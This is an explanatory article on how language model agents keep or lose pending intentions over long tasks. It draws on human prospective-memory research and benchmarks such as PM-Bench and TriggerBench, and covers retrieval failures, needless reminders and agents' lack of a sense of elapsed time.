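# How language model agents keep or lose pending intentions during long tasks

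## What a pending intention is and where an agent keeps it

A pending intention is an action that a user has asked an agent to take later, or that the agent has decided to take later, and that is not yet done, cancelled or out of date. A language model agent uses a language model to choose a long series of actions towards a goal, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. During a job of several days, it will usually have at least one pending intention. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intended action at the right later moment, while busy with something else, prospective memory. A person uses it when they remember to take a pill before dinner. It is distinct from retrospective memory, the recall of past information on request. John Meacham introduced the term "prospective memory" in a paper for the 1975 meeting of the American Psychological Association, and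 computer scientists have tested language model agents for this ability since 2026.

Suppose an agent spends a week moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. On Monday the user adds three instructions. The agent must message Dana, a colleague, when validation confirms that the copied records match the originals. It must shut down the cluster, the group of rented computers that does the copying, at 17:00 on Friday. It must also delete nothing until the user confirms. The agent doesn't need to send the message or shut down the cluster on Monday. By the time it does, it will have worked through days of commands, error messages and repairs.

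Agents can manage increasingly long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress by the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports from evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% under every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

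Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the horizon as the human completion time of tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. The agent's own running time may be quite different. A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for shutting down a cluster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It also describes the existing tasks as "cleaner" than real work. An agent can also finish the migration, and so count as a success, without writing to Dana.

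### The laboratory task and the four phases

Bayen, Rummel and colleagues distinguish two components of remembering to do something in *Prospective Memory*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Human Memory*. The prospective component is remembering that there is something to do, and the retrospective component is remembering what it is and when to do it. If a man forgets to stop at the bakery on his way home but answers "bread" at once when asked what he meant to buy, he has kept the retrospective component and lost the prospective one. Such lapses may make up about half of everyday forgetting, according to 1984 work by Crovitz and Daniel cited in *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), a test of prospective memory in agents.

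The psychologists Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced the standard laboratory task in 1990. Participants work on an ongoing task that needs their attention, such as deciding whether each string of letters on a screen is a word. Experimenters also tell them beforehand to respond to a cue, for example by pressing a special key whenever the name of an animal appears. The cue is rare, nobody reminds them of it, and they have to interrupt the word task to respond. Experimenters record the hit rate, which is the share of cues that get the right response, along with speed and accuracy on the ongoing task. The HED Task Catalog's *Prospective Memory Task* notes that they can also count false alarms to lures, which are items that may look like the cue but call for no response. In the time-based version, participants press a key at set intervals, such as every two minutes. Most studies hide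 the clock until participants ask to see it, so experimenters can record each time they check.

Kliegel, Martin, McDaniel and Einstein proposed a model in 2002, described by Bayen and colleagues, in which an intention passes through four phases. In formation, a person forms the intention and often a plan for it. In retention, the intention stays in long-term memory while other activity prevents the person from rehearsing it. At initiation, the person starts the action, or should. In execution, the person carries it out. The model helps locate failures. Older adults, for example, have particular trouble with planning and initiation, while their retention seems relatively intact. Later researchers divided initiation into detecting the cue, retrieving the intention and fitting it in with the ongoing task, because people sometimes notice the cue and still do not act.

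Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, carried the four phases over to agents, and the message to Dana could fail in any of them:

- At formation, the agent notes "tell Dana when the migration is done", which is a different cue.
- During retention, the instruction drops out of the text that the model receives.
- At initiation, the line reporting that validation passed arrives among several hundred lines of output, and the agent moves on to the next table.
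- At execution, the agent drafts the message and never sends it.

In most of these cases, Dana sees only that no message arrived. A better notes file might help an agent that forgets the intention, but not one that overlooks the cue, so a test that records only whether the message arrived gives little help in choosing a fix.

### How an agent carries anything forward

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and they ordinarily don't change during a job. The model can only take into account as much text at one time as fits in its context window. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold assembles a text from the user's instructions and the record of the work so far, then calls the model. If the output includes a request to use a tool, such as a database query or a message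 service, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Each round is a turn, and a week-long migration may take thousands of turns.

Anything the agent is to do later has to be stored as text or data, and something has to put it in the model's context at the right turn. The model does not run between turns, so if the agent finishes a batch at 15:00 on Friday and stops to wait for a reply, nothing in the model will prompt it to act at 17:00.

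"Memory" and "intention" therefore describe behaviour here. An agent has a pending intention when a later action is outstanding, whether or not the agent goes on to carry it out. Counts of hits and misses cannot show whether anything inside the model resembles a person's resolve to act. Bei and colleagues similarly present their system as a functional approximation of prospective remembering, not as a model of human cognition.

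Agents probably resemble people least in how they retain an intention. A person cannot rehearse an errand all day and has to rely on attention or association to bring it back to mind. An agent receives its instructions again, word for word, at every turn for as long as they stay in its context window. If it still fails to act on them, it is doubtful that it has forgotten them in the human sense.

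### Four instructions that behave differently

The message to Dana is an event-based intention because its cue is an event whose timing nobody knows in advance. The agent may well come across that cue while working, since it has reason to read the validation results anyway. The shutdown is a time-based intention because its cue is a clock time, 17:00 on Friday. The agent knows the exact time from the start, but it won't see that the time has come unless it checks a clock or a line of the migration's output happens to include a timestamp.

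"Delete nothing until I confirm" is a standing constraint, so it applies at every turn from Monday until the user confirms. The agent satisfies it by not deleting anything, and one deletion on Wednesday breaks it, whatever the agent does afterwards. The user's confirmation lifts the ban but doesn't tell the agent to delete anything. If the user has also asked the agent to clear out the old tables after the confirmation, that is a separate, event-based pending intention, which the agent also has to track.

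The agent works toward its overall goal, a complete and correct copy of the records in the new database, throughout the task, so that goal is not deferred. It gives the agent a reason for most of what it does from turn to turn, but nothing in the copying gives the agent a reason to write to Dana.

The instructions can also conflict. If validation is still running at 17:00 on Friday, shutting down the cluster would stop the check, and Dana's cue would not occur. If the cluster keeps some records on temporary disks that are wiped at shutdown, an agent that follows the time-based instruction exactly would break the constraint. An agent can remember all three instructions and still not know which should give way. It would be sensible to ask the user on Friday morning, but the agent would also have to remember to do that.

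### Where the intention can sit

An agent's designers can keep a pending intention in roughly four places, or in a combination of them. It can stay in the conversation, or the agent can write it to a notes file. It can also go into an intention store, a record outside the context that lists pending intentions with their cues and status. Finally, the agent can pass it to an external scheduler, a service that starts a program at a set time or on a set signal.

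| Place | What brings it back | What can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The scaffold resends the text at each turn | A summary replaces the older text and omits the instruction, or the work moves to a new session |
| Notes file | The agent opens the file | The agent never writes the note, never reopens the file, or overwrites it |
| Intention store | The scaffold or the model compares the entries with new events | The entry is missing, names the wrong cue, or remains after a cancellation |
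| External scheduler | A clock or signal starts a job or wakes the agent | Nobody creates the job, the machine is down at the set time, or a change of plan never reaches it |

An agent can keep an intention in the conversation without any extra machinery, and this preserves the user's exact words for as long as they fit in the context window. On a long job they may stop fitting, and many scaffolds then use context compaction, which replaces earlier history with a shorter version. Notes survive compaction, but the agent has to remember to look at them. Notes can also run out of room. In one of the set-ups that Liu and Gabriel tested, the agent kept a to-do ledger of at most five items, with an instruction to retain the most urgent or likely, so it had no place for a sixth intention, even one that might become important later. Intention stores impose more structure. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making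 Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, built one with typed entries for agents that run on small models.

A scheduler can run the Friday shutdown at 17:00 without a model turn. It will also shut the cluster down if the user wrote on Thursday, "leave the cluster up until Monday", and the agent agreed but did not cancel the job. That shutdown would be wrong even though the original intention was kept. For Dana's message, a scheduler works only if validation emits a signal that software can recognise. If deciding whether validation passes requires reading a report and judging whether the remaining mismatches are harmless, the model has to be involved.

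### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Liu and Gabriel adapted the human paradigm into a test for agents by simulating a week in 80 steps. At each step the agent picks one of three everyday activities, which stands in for the ongoing task, and may also select deferred actions from a menu that mixes real intentions with lures. The test only partly resembles the laboratory version, because the menu lists the candidate actions and so provides some reminders that people don't get. The test also scores the choice of everyday activity only as a valid or invalid reply, whereas psychologists measure how well people keep up the ongoing task.

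Scoring depends on the difference between pending and due. In one breakfast scene, the menu offers both "Take antibiotic at breakfast" and "Finish the intake form". Only the antibiotic is due, though the form may also be a real intention for later. Taking a due action at the right step is a hit, leaving it undone is a miss, and taking an action that is not due is a false alarm.

Suppose that over a week 10 actions fall due, and that an agent takes 8 actions, 6 of them correct. It has 6 hits, 4 misses and 2 false alarms. Precision is the share of the actions taken that were right, 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of the due actions that the agent took, 6/10 or 60%. F1 combines the two:

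F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) = 12 / (12 + 2 + 4) = 12/18 = 67%.

Set-F1, the main score in *PM-Bench*, applies this formula to the totals over all steps. It is low for agents that act far too often and for agents that act far too rarely. If 10 actions are due, an agent that takes 50 actions and catches all 10 has a recall of 100% but an F1 of 33%. An agent that takes only 3 actions, all correct, has a precision of 100% but an F1 of 46%. The best of the eight set-ups that Liu and Gabriel tried averaged 65.1% across eight models, and the highest score for any single model was 79.1%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

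The test's formula counts each late action twice, as a miss at the step where it was due and as a false alarm at the step where it came. Bei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with their own memory system on this test. Their published rates work out to 57 of 81 intentions on time, 4 late and 20 missed, with 8 other false alarms, which gives a score of 114/150, or 76%. If late actions counted as hits, the score would be 81%. Whether the stricter score is fairer depends on the task. Dana may not mind hearing an hour late that validation has passed, but a cluster left running past 17:00 costs money for every extra hour.

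## Acting on an event: recalling a fact versus noticing that it matters now

If the user asked the agent whether it was supposed to tell someone when validation passed, and the instruction was still in the context window, the agent would very likely answer "Dana". Acting on the event is harder because nobody asks that question when validation passes, so the event itself has to prompt the agent to remember. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, a review of the human research, gives the example of a person who has a message for a friend. When they meet, they talk about how the friend is feeling, and nobody tells the person to search their memory for a message.

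### Why some cues bring an intention back

Whether a cue works without such a prompt depends partly on what the person is doing when it appears. A cue is focal if the ongoing task already makes people process the features they had in mind when they formed the intention, and non-focal otherwise. In the word-decision task, "rake" is a focal cue because participants have to read it as a word anyway. If they have to press the key at any word beginning with r, the cue is non-focal because the task gives them no reason to attend to first letters. A particular syllable inside the strings, the example in *Looking for cues over time*, is non-focal for the same reason. Some psychologists also use "focal" for cues that are specific, such as one word as opposed to any animal, so a cue can be focal in one sense but not the other.

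*Dual pathways* describes a 2010 experiment in which Scullin and colleagues showed the cue only once, after more than 500 word decisions. By then, participants with a focal cue had stopped looking out for it, and those with a non-focal cue were hardly looking either. Participants with the focal cue still performed well. Those with the non-focal cue performed very poorly, and their success depended on whether they happened to be checking around the time the cue appeared. Such results support the multiprocess theory, which holds that people sometimes remember by checking and sometimes because the cue itself brings the intention to mind. The two kinds of cue also seem to involve different brain regions. In *Effects of cue focality on the neural mechanisms of prospective memory*, Cona, Bisiacchi and colleagues (2016) pooled imaging studies and found that retrieval relied mainly on the left anterior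 prefrontal cortex with non-focal cues, and on the cerebellum and ventral parietal regions with focal ones.

A cue can also bring back an intention that is not due. In a 2014 study by Einstein and colleagues, also described in *Dual pathways*, experimenters told 82 participants that their intention would not apply until later, then occasionally interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. None mentioned the intention before the cue appeared, but about 40% did just after it first appeared. Bei and colleagues point out that agents face the same problem. In their example, a user asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A discussion of revisions may well bring the request back, but sharing the slides then would be premature.

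The association between cue and action also affects whether people remember to act. In *Cue-focused and reflexive-associative processes in prospective memory retrieval*, McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004) compared cue-action pairs that were already associated, such as "needle" and "thread", with pairs that were not. Participants did better with associated pairs, and dividing their attention made them miss more only when the pairs were unassociated.

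If agents resemble people in this respect, they should act reliably when an event resembles the instruction or is strongly associated with it. They should miss more events that are neither similar to the instruction nor strongly associated with it, and extra work should increase misses most for those events.

### A test without a request for a reminder

In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in three-part conversations. Early on, the user mentions something in passing, for example that their cello is in the trunk of the taxi. The conversation then moves to other matters for some turns. Finally, the user gives the trigger by saying that the taxi has pulled up at home. A good reply includes a reminder about the cello, although neither remark calls for one by itself. Zhang and colleagues call the early remark a latent constraint, but it is often a plain fact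 rather than a rule.

The scenarios fall into five groups, which they call dimensions:

| Dimension | Early remark and later trigger | Scenarios | Pairs with no content word in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-Tracking | The user will share their screen with a client; later they are about to open their bank account | 108 | 94% |
| Temporal Grounding | Cell samples must go into the centrifuge in 45 minutes; after 38 minutes the user leaves for lunch | 143 | 98% |
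| Logical Adherence | The user must not order takeout above $50; later they ask for an $85 sushi platter | 133 | 5% |
| Attention Recovery | The user breaks off a performance review to help a cousin with a maths problem; later the problem is solved | 56 | 96% |
| Safe Coding | A developer disables an administrator check while debugging; later they send the code to production | 48 | 58% |

Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 scenarios by hand, used a language model to produce more, and discarded the flawed ones, which left 488. They kept a scenario only if OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the reminder when shown just the constraint and the trigger, and never gave it in five attempts when shown the trigger alone. This removed scenarios that nobody could solve and most of those that a model could solve by common sense.

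Each scenario has a clean version and an overloaded one, in which the user adds an unrelated request to the trigger. For instance, the researcher going to lunch also asks for five high-protein plant foods. Three dimensions also have negative versions, in which no reminder is needed because the user has dealt with the problem or the rule does not apply. In total, there are 1,265 tasks. The 440 non-coding scenarios also have a recall question about the same conversation, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?" The conversations average about 2,500 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues lengthened them with unrelated dialogue to as many as 100,000. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the right reminder. On a sample of 104 replies, it agreed with one human annotator 94% of the time and with another 93% of the time.

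For everything except coding, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) tells the models to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, broken rules and unfinished tasks. It also says that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget. This is a general instruction to remind the user, but it doesn't specify which remark matters at which moment.

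### Recall stays high while action falls

When asked directly, GPT-4o recalled the fact at least 98% of the time in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens. When it was not asked, the share of clean cases in which it gave the reminder fell from over 90% to under 40%. The rate for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering fell from 96% to 44%. GPT-4o evidently still had access to the information, so storing it more safely would not have prevented the drop in its reminders.

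Much of the decline came within the first few pages of unrelated talk. The score above 90% is for conversations reduced to the constraint and the trigger. In the ordinary conversations of about 2,500 tokens, GPT-4o scored only 62.9% on clean cases, including coding.

The recall questions are also easier because they use familiar words. A question about "the laptop charger" repeats words from the remark about the charger, while most triggers repeat none. Other tests have avoided this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one called NoLiMa, in which a text may mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A recall question of that kind, or one like "Is there anything I should do before I get out?", would separate the effect of being asked from the effect of familiar words. Without such a question, we can't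 tell how much of the gap between 98% and 40% comes from each effect.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models did better when they wrote their own reply to the early remark than when they received a conversation that already included the reply. They compare this to the "generation effect", in which people remember material better if they produced it themselves. An agent may similarly gain a little from confirming an instruction in its own words, though its reply also puts a second copy of the instruction in the context.

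### Is an echo of the instruction a focal cue?

A person deciding whether "rake" is a word may ignore its first letter, so that letter can be a non-focal cue. A language model processes the whole trigger whatever the task, so no part of it is non-focal in quite that sense. But triggers vary in how closely they resemble the earlier remark, and this may have a similar effect.

Zhang and colleagues measured the resemblance by counting shared content words, excluding common words and those shorter than four letters. In State-Tracking, Temporal Grounding and Attention Recovery, at least 94% of the pairs shared none. They also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and are similar for texts with similar meanings. In Temporal Grounding, the remark was slightly less similar to its trigger (0.46) than to the unrelated turns in between (0.51). Logical Adherence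 was the exception on both measures, since a request to order sushi naturally resembles a rule about orders. GPT-4o still gave about 90% of the Logical Adherence reminders at 100,000 tokens, while its scores dropped steeply in the three dimensions with almost no shared words.

The comparison with focal cues predicts this, but Attention Recovery only partly fits. Its remarks and triggers share almost no words, yet GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 96.4% of the ordinary clean conversations, about the same as in Logical Adherence (96.2%). This is probably because the user, when breaking off, promises to return to the work once the cousin's problem is done. The user has named the event to wait for, which strongly links the cue to the action. With 40,000 tokens of context, the score fell to 73.2%, against 90.2% for Logical Adherence. Resemblance between the remark and the trigger may therefore matter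 more as the text between them grows.

The dimensions also differ in more than wording. In Logical Adherence, the user may ask the assistant to do exactly what the rule forbids, so the model is already processing that request when the rule becomes relevant. Psychologists can give two groups the same ongoing task and vary only the cue. An equivalent test for models would pair one early remark with two triggers, one that shares its wording and one that doesn't. Until someone runs that test, the similarity to focal cues is plausible but unproven for long contexts.

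### Why similarity search misses the instruction

Many memory systems store earlier text outside the context window and fetch the pieces whose embeddings most resemble the current message. If the message doesn't resemble a stored instruction, the search has little basis for retrieving it. GPT-4.1 scored 51.6% over all tasks with a standard search that fetched six earlier turns, and 60.0% with the whole conversation in its context. Mem0 and A-MEM, two more elaborate systems that also rely on search, scored 53.2% and 41.4%.

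One conversation about photography shows how the search fails. The user mentions that they and their partner always drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 PM. Later, at 4:35, they say they have been reorganising camera files all afternoon and ask what time it is. All three search-based systems retrieved material about photography and told the user the time, but didn't mention the toast.

A fourth system, a simplified version of the agent memory system Letta, gave the reminder. It keeps a block of up to 2,000 characters in the prompt at every turn, and after each turn a model decides whether to add anything new. This system scored 62.3%, the best of the memory systems but only 2.3 points above the plain long context. It did much better on overloaded tasks (53.9% against 36.7%) and much worse on negative ones (54.7% against 76.8%), so keeping notes in the prompt also produced more needless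 reminders. The system also depends on what the model writes down. The block held 93% of the relevant remarks in Temporal Grounding, but only 33% in State-Tracking. An appointment is easy to recognise as important, while the place where somebody left a bag may not seem important until they leave without it.

TriggerBench may exaggerate the problem because it deliberately uses triggers that don't resemble the remarks. For *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) had a language model write two batches of similar dialogues without tuning them against the search. He counted a dialogue as hard if the instruction ranked in the less similar half of it, and only 17% of the first batch and 29% of the second were hard. But an instruction in the more similar half could still rank too low to be found. Ordinary search placed the instruction among its top five results in 55% of the easier dialogues and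 none of the hard ones, or 41 of 96 tasks overall. The set is small and synthetic, but search missed more than half of the instructions even with natural wording.

Search can also find the event but miss what should follow from it. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a character called Eldon dances a private jig whenever the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. When asked whether Eldon would dance now that she had given him one, the system retrieved a note about her thumbs-up and another about his modesty, but nothing about the jig. The model answered that a jig was unlikely.

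Better retrieval would fix only some of these failures. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of memory in long dialogues with fictional characters, audited 100 failed replies. In 36, the relevant memory never reached the model, and in the other 64, the model received it but didn't use it. *UTILMEM* (2026) also found that systems with strong factual recall did not reliably use the same evidence well in a task. Later work has redesigned retrieval around intentions, which may help more when the memory never reaches the model than when the model receives it and doesn't use it.

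### Asking for the reminder, and asking for something else as well

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the early remarks as explicit requests, deliberately without describing the trigger. For example, to a remark about luggage at the far end of a train carriage, they added a request to alert the user if they were about to move on and seemed to have forgotten it. With these requests, GPT-4.1's score rose from 57.4% to 100% on the clean State-Tracking tasks and from 58.7% to 81.1% on Temporal Grounding. With 40,000 tokens of context, its State-Tracking score rose from 31.5% to 80.6%.

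The fall from over 90% to under 40% probably overstates the risk that an agent will forget to write to Dana. When a user merely mentions where the cello is, the model has to work out that there is anything to do. That ability is useful, but people in the standard laboratory task don't need it, because the experimenter gives them both the cue and the action. The tasks with an explicit request are closer to prospective memory and to the instruction about Dana, which is more explicit still because it names the event.

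The risk is larger if something else arrives at the same moment. When the user added an unrelated request to the trigger, GPT-4.1's score on State-Tracking with 40,000 tokens of context was only 40.7%, even though the user had asked for the reminder. In the main experiment, where nobody had asked, every model did worse on overloaded tasks:

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Negative | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
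| Qwen3-32B | 49.8% | 13.1% | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 68.7% | 35.7% | 69.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 96.7% | 87.7% | 46.4% | 81.7% |
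| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% | 83.2% |

The trigger is worded the same in the clean and overloaded versions, so the loss must come from the added request. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the interference people experience when they do two tasks at once. The system prompt may contribute, since its first instruction is to answer the user's actual question "directly and concisely". A clean trigger often contains no question for the reminder to compete with.

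Even on Logical Adherence, where the triggers resemble the rule, GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.2% to 64.7% when the user added a request. This differs from the finding that divided attention did not harm people's performance when the cue and the action were strongly associated. Explicitly asking for the reminder raised the model's score to 87.2%.

Reasoning at high effort raised GPT-5.2's score on overloaded tasks from 64.6% to 91.6%, and the score was still 78.3% with 40,000 tokens of context. A model that writes out its thoughts before answering can consider both the request and the earlier conversation, but Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether GPT-5.2 used its reasoning that way.

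### Needless reminders: errors or caution?

At high effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98.2% of the needed reminders on clean tasks, but it stayed silent in only 43.9% of the tasks that needed none. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the most proactive models overfit to a habit of always reminding. If so, GPT-5.2's reasoning did not cause the habit, because it stayed silent about as rarely (42.9%) without any reasoning. The overall score penalizes the habit only lightly. Since 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for a reminder, a model that gave all of those reminders but also gave one in every other task would score 77%. Only GPT-5.2 at medium and high effort scored higher.

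Some of the needless reminders look like reasonable caution. In the negative version of the coding example, the developer notices the disabled check and writes, "Let me put that back before I forget." The developer then asks to put the code into production without confirming that the check is back. A careful colleague might ask about it, but the scoring counts a reminder there as a false alarm. In one version of the cello story, the user says the driver has just reminded them, which does not mean that they have the cello. The system prompt also favours speaking up. Caution is much harder to justify when the user orders a $25 sandwich under a $50 limit, because a warning about the limit would be wrong.

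If the models raised false alarms only because their prompt encouraged reminders, a different prompt should stop them. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to keep silent unless a reminder was absolutely necessary, and warned it that false alarms carried a heavy penalty. On a sample of 60 negative tasks, the number it got right rose from 25 to 33, but its score on overloaded tasks fell from 92% to 57%. Urging GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" raised its clean score from 60% to 88% and lowered its negative score from 88% to 53%. Both prompts mostly changed how readily the models spoke, and did much less to help them distinguish unresolved problems from resolved ones. Caution therefore probably accounts for only part of the false alarms.

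The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does. An unneeded sentence about a cello is a small nuisance, but an unneeded message to Dana could lead her to start using records that nobody has checked. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, treats needless intervention and missed help as symmetric failures, both harmful. TriggerBench scores only what models write in a chat, so it can't show whether a model that gives reminders too freely would also act too freely.

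### Newer models

The newest model in the TriggerBench results is GPT-5.2, which is no longer current. No scores for later models appear to have been published by December 2026. This may be partly because the data was still unreleased in September, as Groff noted that month.

The closest evidence comes from *PM-Bench*, the simulated week with a menu of actions, on which Liu and Gabriel tested the newer GPT-5.4. Bei and colleagues used the same test to compare models with and without a memory system. Similarity search helped there, probably because the menu names the actions, which gives the search words to match. Calculated from their reported rates, Claude Sonnet 4.5's on-time actions rose from 35 to 49 out of 81 with the memory system, while false alarms barely changed, from 18 to 17. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, on-time actions rose from 39 to 46 and false alarms from 46 to 60. GPT-4o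 gained 8 on-time actions and 10 false alarms. For two of the three models, retrieving more intentions also came with more actions at the wrong time. These results don't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap between recall and unprompted action, because *PM-Bench* has no matched recall questions.

### Does a hard problem use up "spare capacity"?

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues placed a difficult mathematics problem between the early remark and the trigger. They combined each of 100 clean scenarios, 20 from each dimension, with all 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, for a total of 3,000 trials. In each trial, Qwen3-235B Thinking solved the problem, with its full reasoning left in the conversation, and then received the trigger.

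The model gave fewer reminders the more it had written. It gave about 76% of the reminders on problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% on those that took about 50,000. The correlation between the reminder rate and the logarithm of the average reasoning length was −0.91. Among trials with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the reminder more often when it had solved the problem (47.1% of 272 trials) than when it had failed (37.8% of 143). Zhang and colleagues infer that a problem beyond the model's ability leaves it less spare reasoning capacity, and that reminders could serve as a measure of that capacity.

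The 9.3-point difference is weaker evidence than its description as statistically robust suggests. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07, and that comparison treats all the trials as independent, although many share the same problem. The band, from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, is also wide. On the overall trend, moving from the shorter end to the longer end would by itself lower performance by six or seven points, so if the failed attempts were mostly at the longer end, length would explain part of the difference.

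"Spare capacity" also suggests something like fatigue, but a language model has no obvious way to get tired. By the time the trigger arrives, the model has finished the mathematics and carries nothing forward from it except text. If the scaffold deleted the reasoning, the model would receive the same input as if it had found the answer at once. Zhang and colleagues had to alter the chat format to keep the reasoning in the input. A simpler explanation is that the length of the text between the remark and the trigger hurts performance, as the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests. The content may matter too. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) proposes that material from a demanding task weakens the influence of an instruction that is still in the context. A failed attempt full of abandoned approaches might weaken it more than a successful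 attempt of the same length.

The results by dimension don't settle the matter. After the mathematics, the model still gave 98.7% of the reminders in Logical Adherence, but only 26.3% in Temporal Grounding. A general loss of capacity should have hurt both, unless triggers that echo the remark need hardly any capacity, as seems to be the case for focal cues in people. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length, or with another model's failed attempt, could separate the explanations. If reminders fell just as far, the drop would be due to the text in the context rather than the effort of solving the problem.

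## Acting at a set time without a sense of elapsed time

When validation passes, the migration produces a line of text that can remind the agent of Dana, but no similar text appears when the shutdown is due at 17:00 on Friday.

People face the same difficulty and usually find time-based intentions harder to remember than event-based ones. In *Is Time-Based Prospective Remembering Mediated by Self-Initiated Rehearsals?*, Kvavilashvili and Fisher point out that theories about how an event brings an intention to mind cannot explain how someone remembers to make a phone call at 2 p.m. There is no event to associate with the call, so the person has to think of it unprompted.

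### How people watch the clock

In 1982 Harris and Wilkins had people watch a two-hour film and hold up cards at set times, 3 or 9 minutes apart. The clock was behind them, so they had to turn around to read it. They checked it more often as the target time approached. Harris and Wilkins described this behaviour with the test-wait-test-exit model, in which a person checks the time (test) and, if it is too early, goes back to the film (wait). They repeat this until they see that the time has come, then act and leave the loop (exit). The method fails if a wait runs past the target time.

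Ceci and Bronfenbrenner (1985) studied 10- and 14-year-olds who played a video game while waiting 30 minutes to take cupcakes out of an oven or disconnect a battery charger. At home, the children checked the clock often at the start, seldom in the middle and often again towards the end. The early checks may have helped them judge how fast time was passing, so they could then play undisturbed. *Temporal dynamics* (Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith, 2026) cites this study as evidence that success depends on checking near the target time rather than on the total number of checks.

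Adults also check the clock most often just before the target time. Participants in *Neural Mechanisms of Time-Based Prospective Memory* looked at the clock an average of 4.23 times in the last minute before the target and 2.73 times in all the earlier minutes combined. They responded within 10 seconds of the target 88% of the time. In *The cost of monitoring in time-based prospective memory*, people who lost money by checking the clock checked it less and became less accurate.

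*Prospective Remembering Involves Time Estimation and Memory Processes* (2006) quotes other psychologists who called the model "slightly dated" and "based mainly on intuition". The model also does not explain what prompts a person to check. To find out, Kvavilashvili and Fisher asked 40 students to phone them at an agreed time seven days later and to note in a diary each time they thought of the call. In this study and two further ones, the thought came to people automatically more often than through deliberate effort. Chance reminders can also help, as about a third of Harris and Wilkins's participants said that references to time in the film, such as shots of an airport clock, had reminded them of their task.

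People may also rely less on an inner sense of duration than one would expect. *Keeping the Time* changed the speed of the clock that participants consulted. They checked a slow clock more often, which suggests that they were tracking how close the displayed time was to the target rather than how long the wait felt. An agent's dependence on an external clock is therefore not so unusual, although an agent, unlike a person, may not be running between checks.

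### What a model can find out about time

Suppose an agent's turn ends at 14:00 and its next begins at 16:30. The model receives the earlier conversation and the result of whatever command was running. Without a timestamp, this text could be the same as it would be after a two-second gap.

The model receives no information about the time while it is writing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 20 on a consumer one, or 8 through a provider's network service. Nothing in the prompt indicates which applies. The model can learn the time only from a timestamp in its input, a clock tool it calls, or a message that a scheduler sends at a set time.

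To shut down the cluster on time, the agent needs several abilities that can fail separately:

| Ability | Question on Friday | What can supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the time now | Is it 17:00 yet? | A timestamp or a clock tool |
| Estimating elapsed time | How long has this check been running? | Two timestamps, or else a guess |
| Estimating how long its own work will take | Will a job that starts at 16:40 finish by 17:00? | Records of similar jobs, or else a guess |
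| Being awake at the right moment | Will the model run at 17:00? | Work that is still going on, a timed pause, or a scheduler |

### Having the time and using it

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents account for the time between messages. In each conversation, an agent had already looked something up or carried out a request, and the user later asked another question. The agent could answer from the old result or call a tool again. A share price needs a new lookup after a few minutes, but a published specification probably does not.

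Cheng and colleagues built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios and gave each a short, a medium and a long gap. At least five people judged whether each case called for a tool, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. The score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that needed a tool and its accuracy on cases that did not, so guessing gives 50%.

The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Stating the elapsed time directly, so that the models didn't have to calculate it, made little difference. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not the case needed it. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information was.

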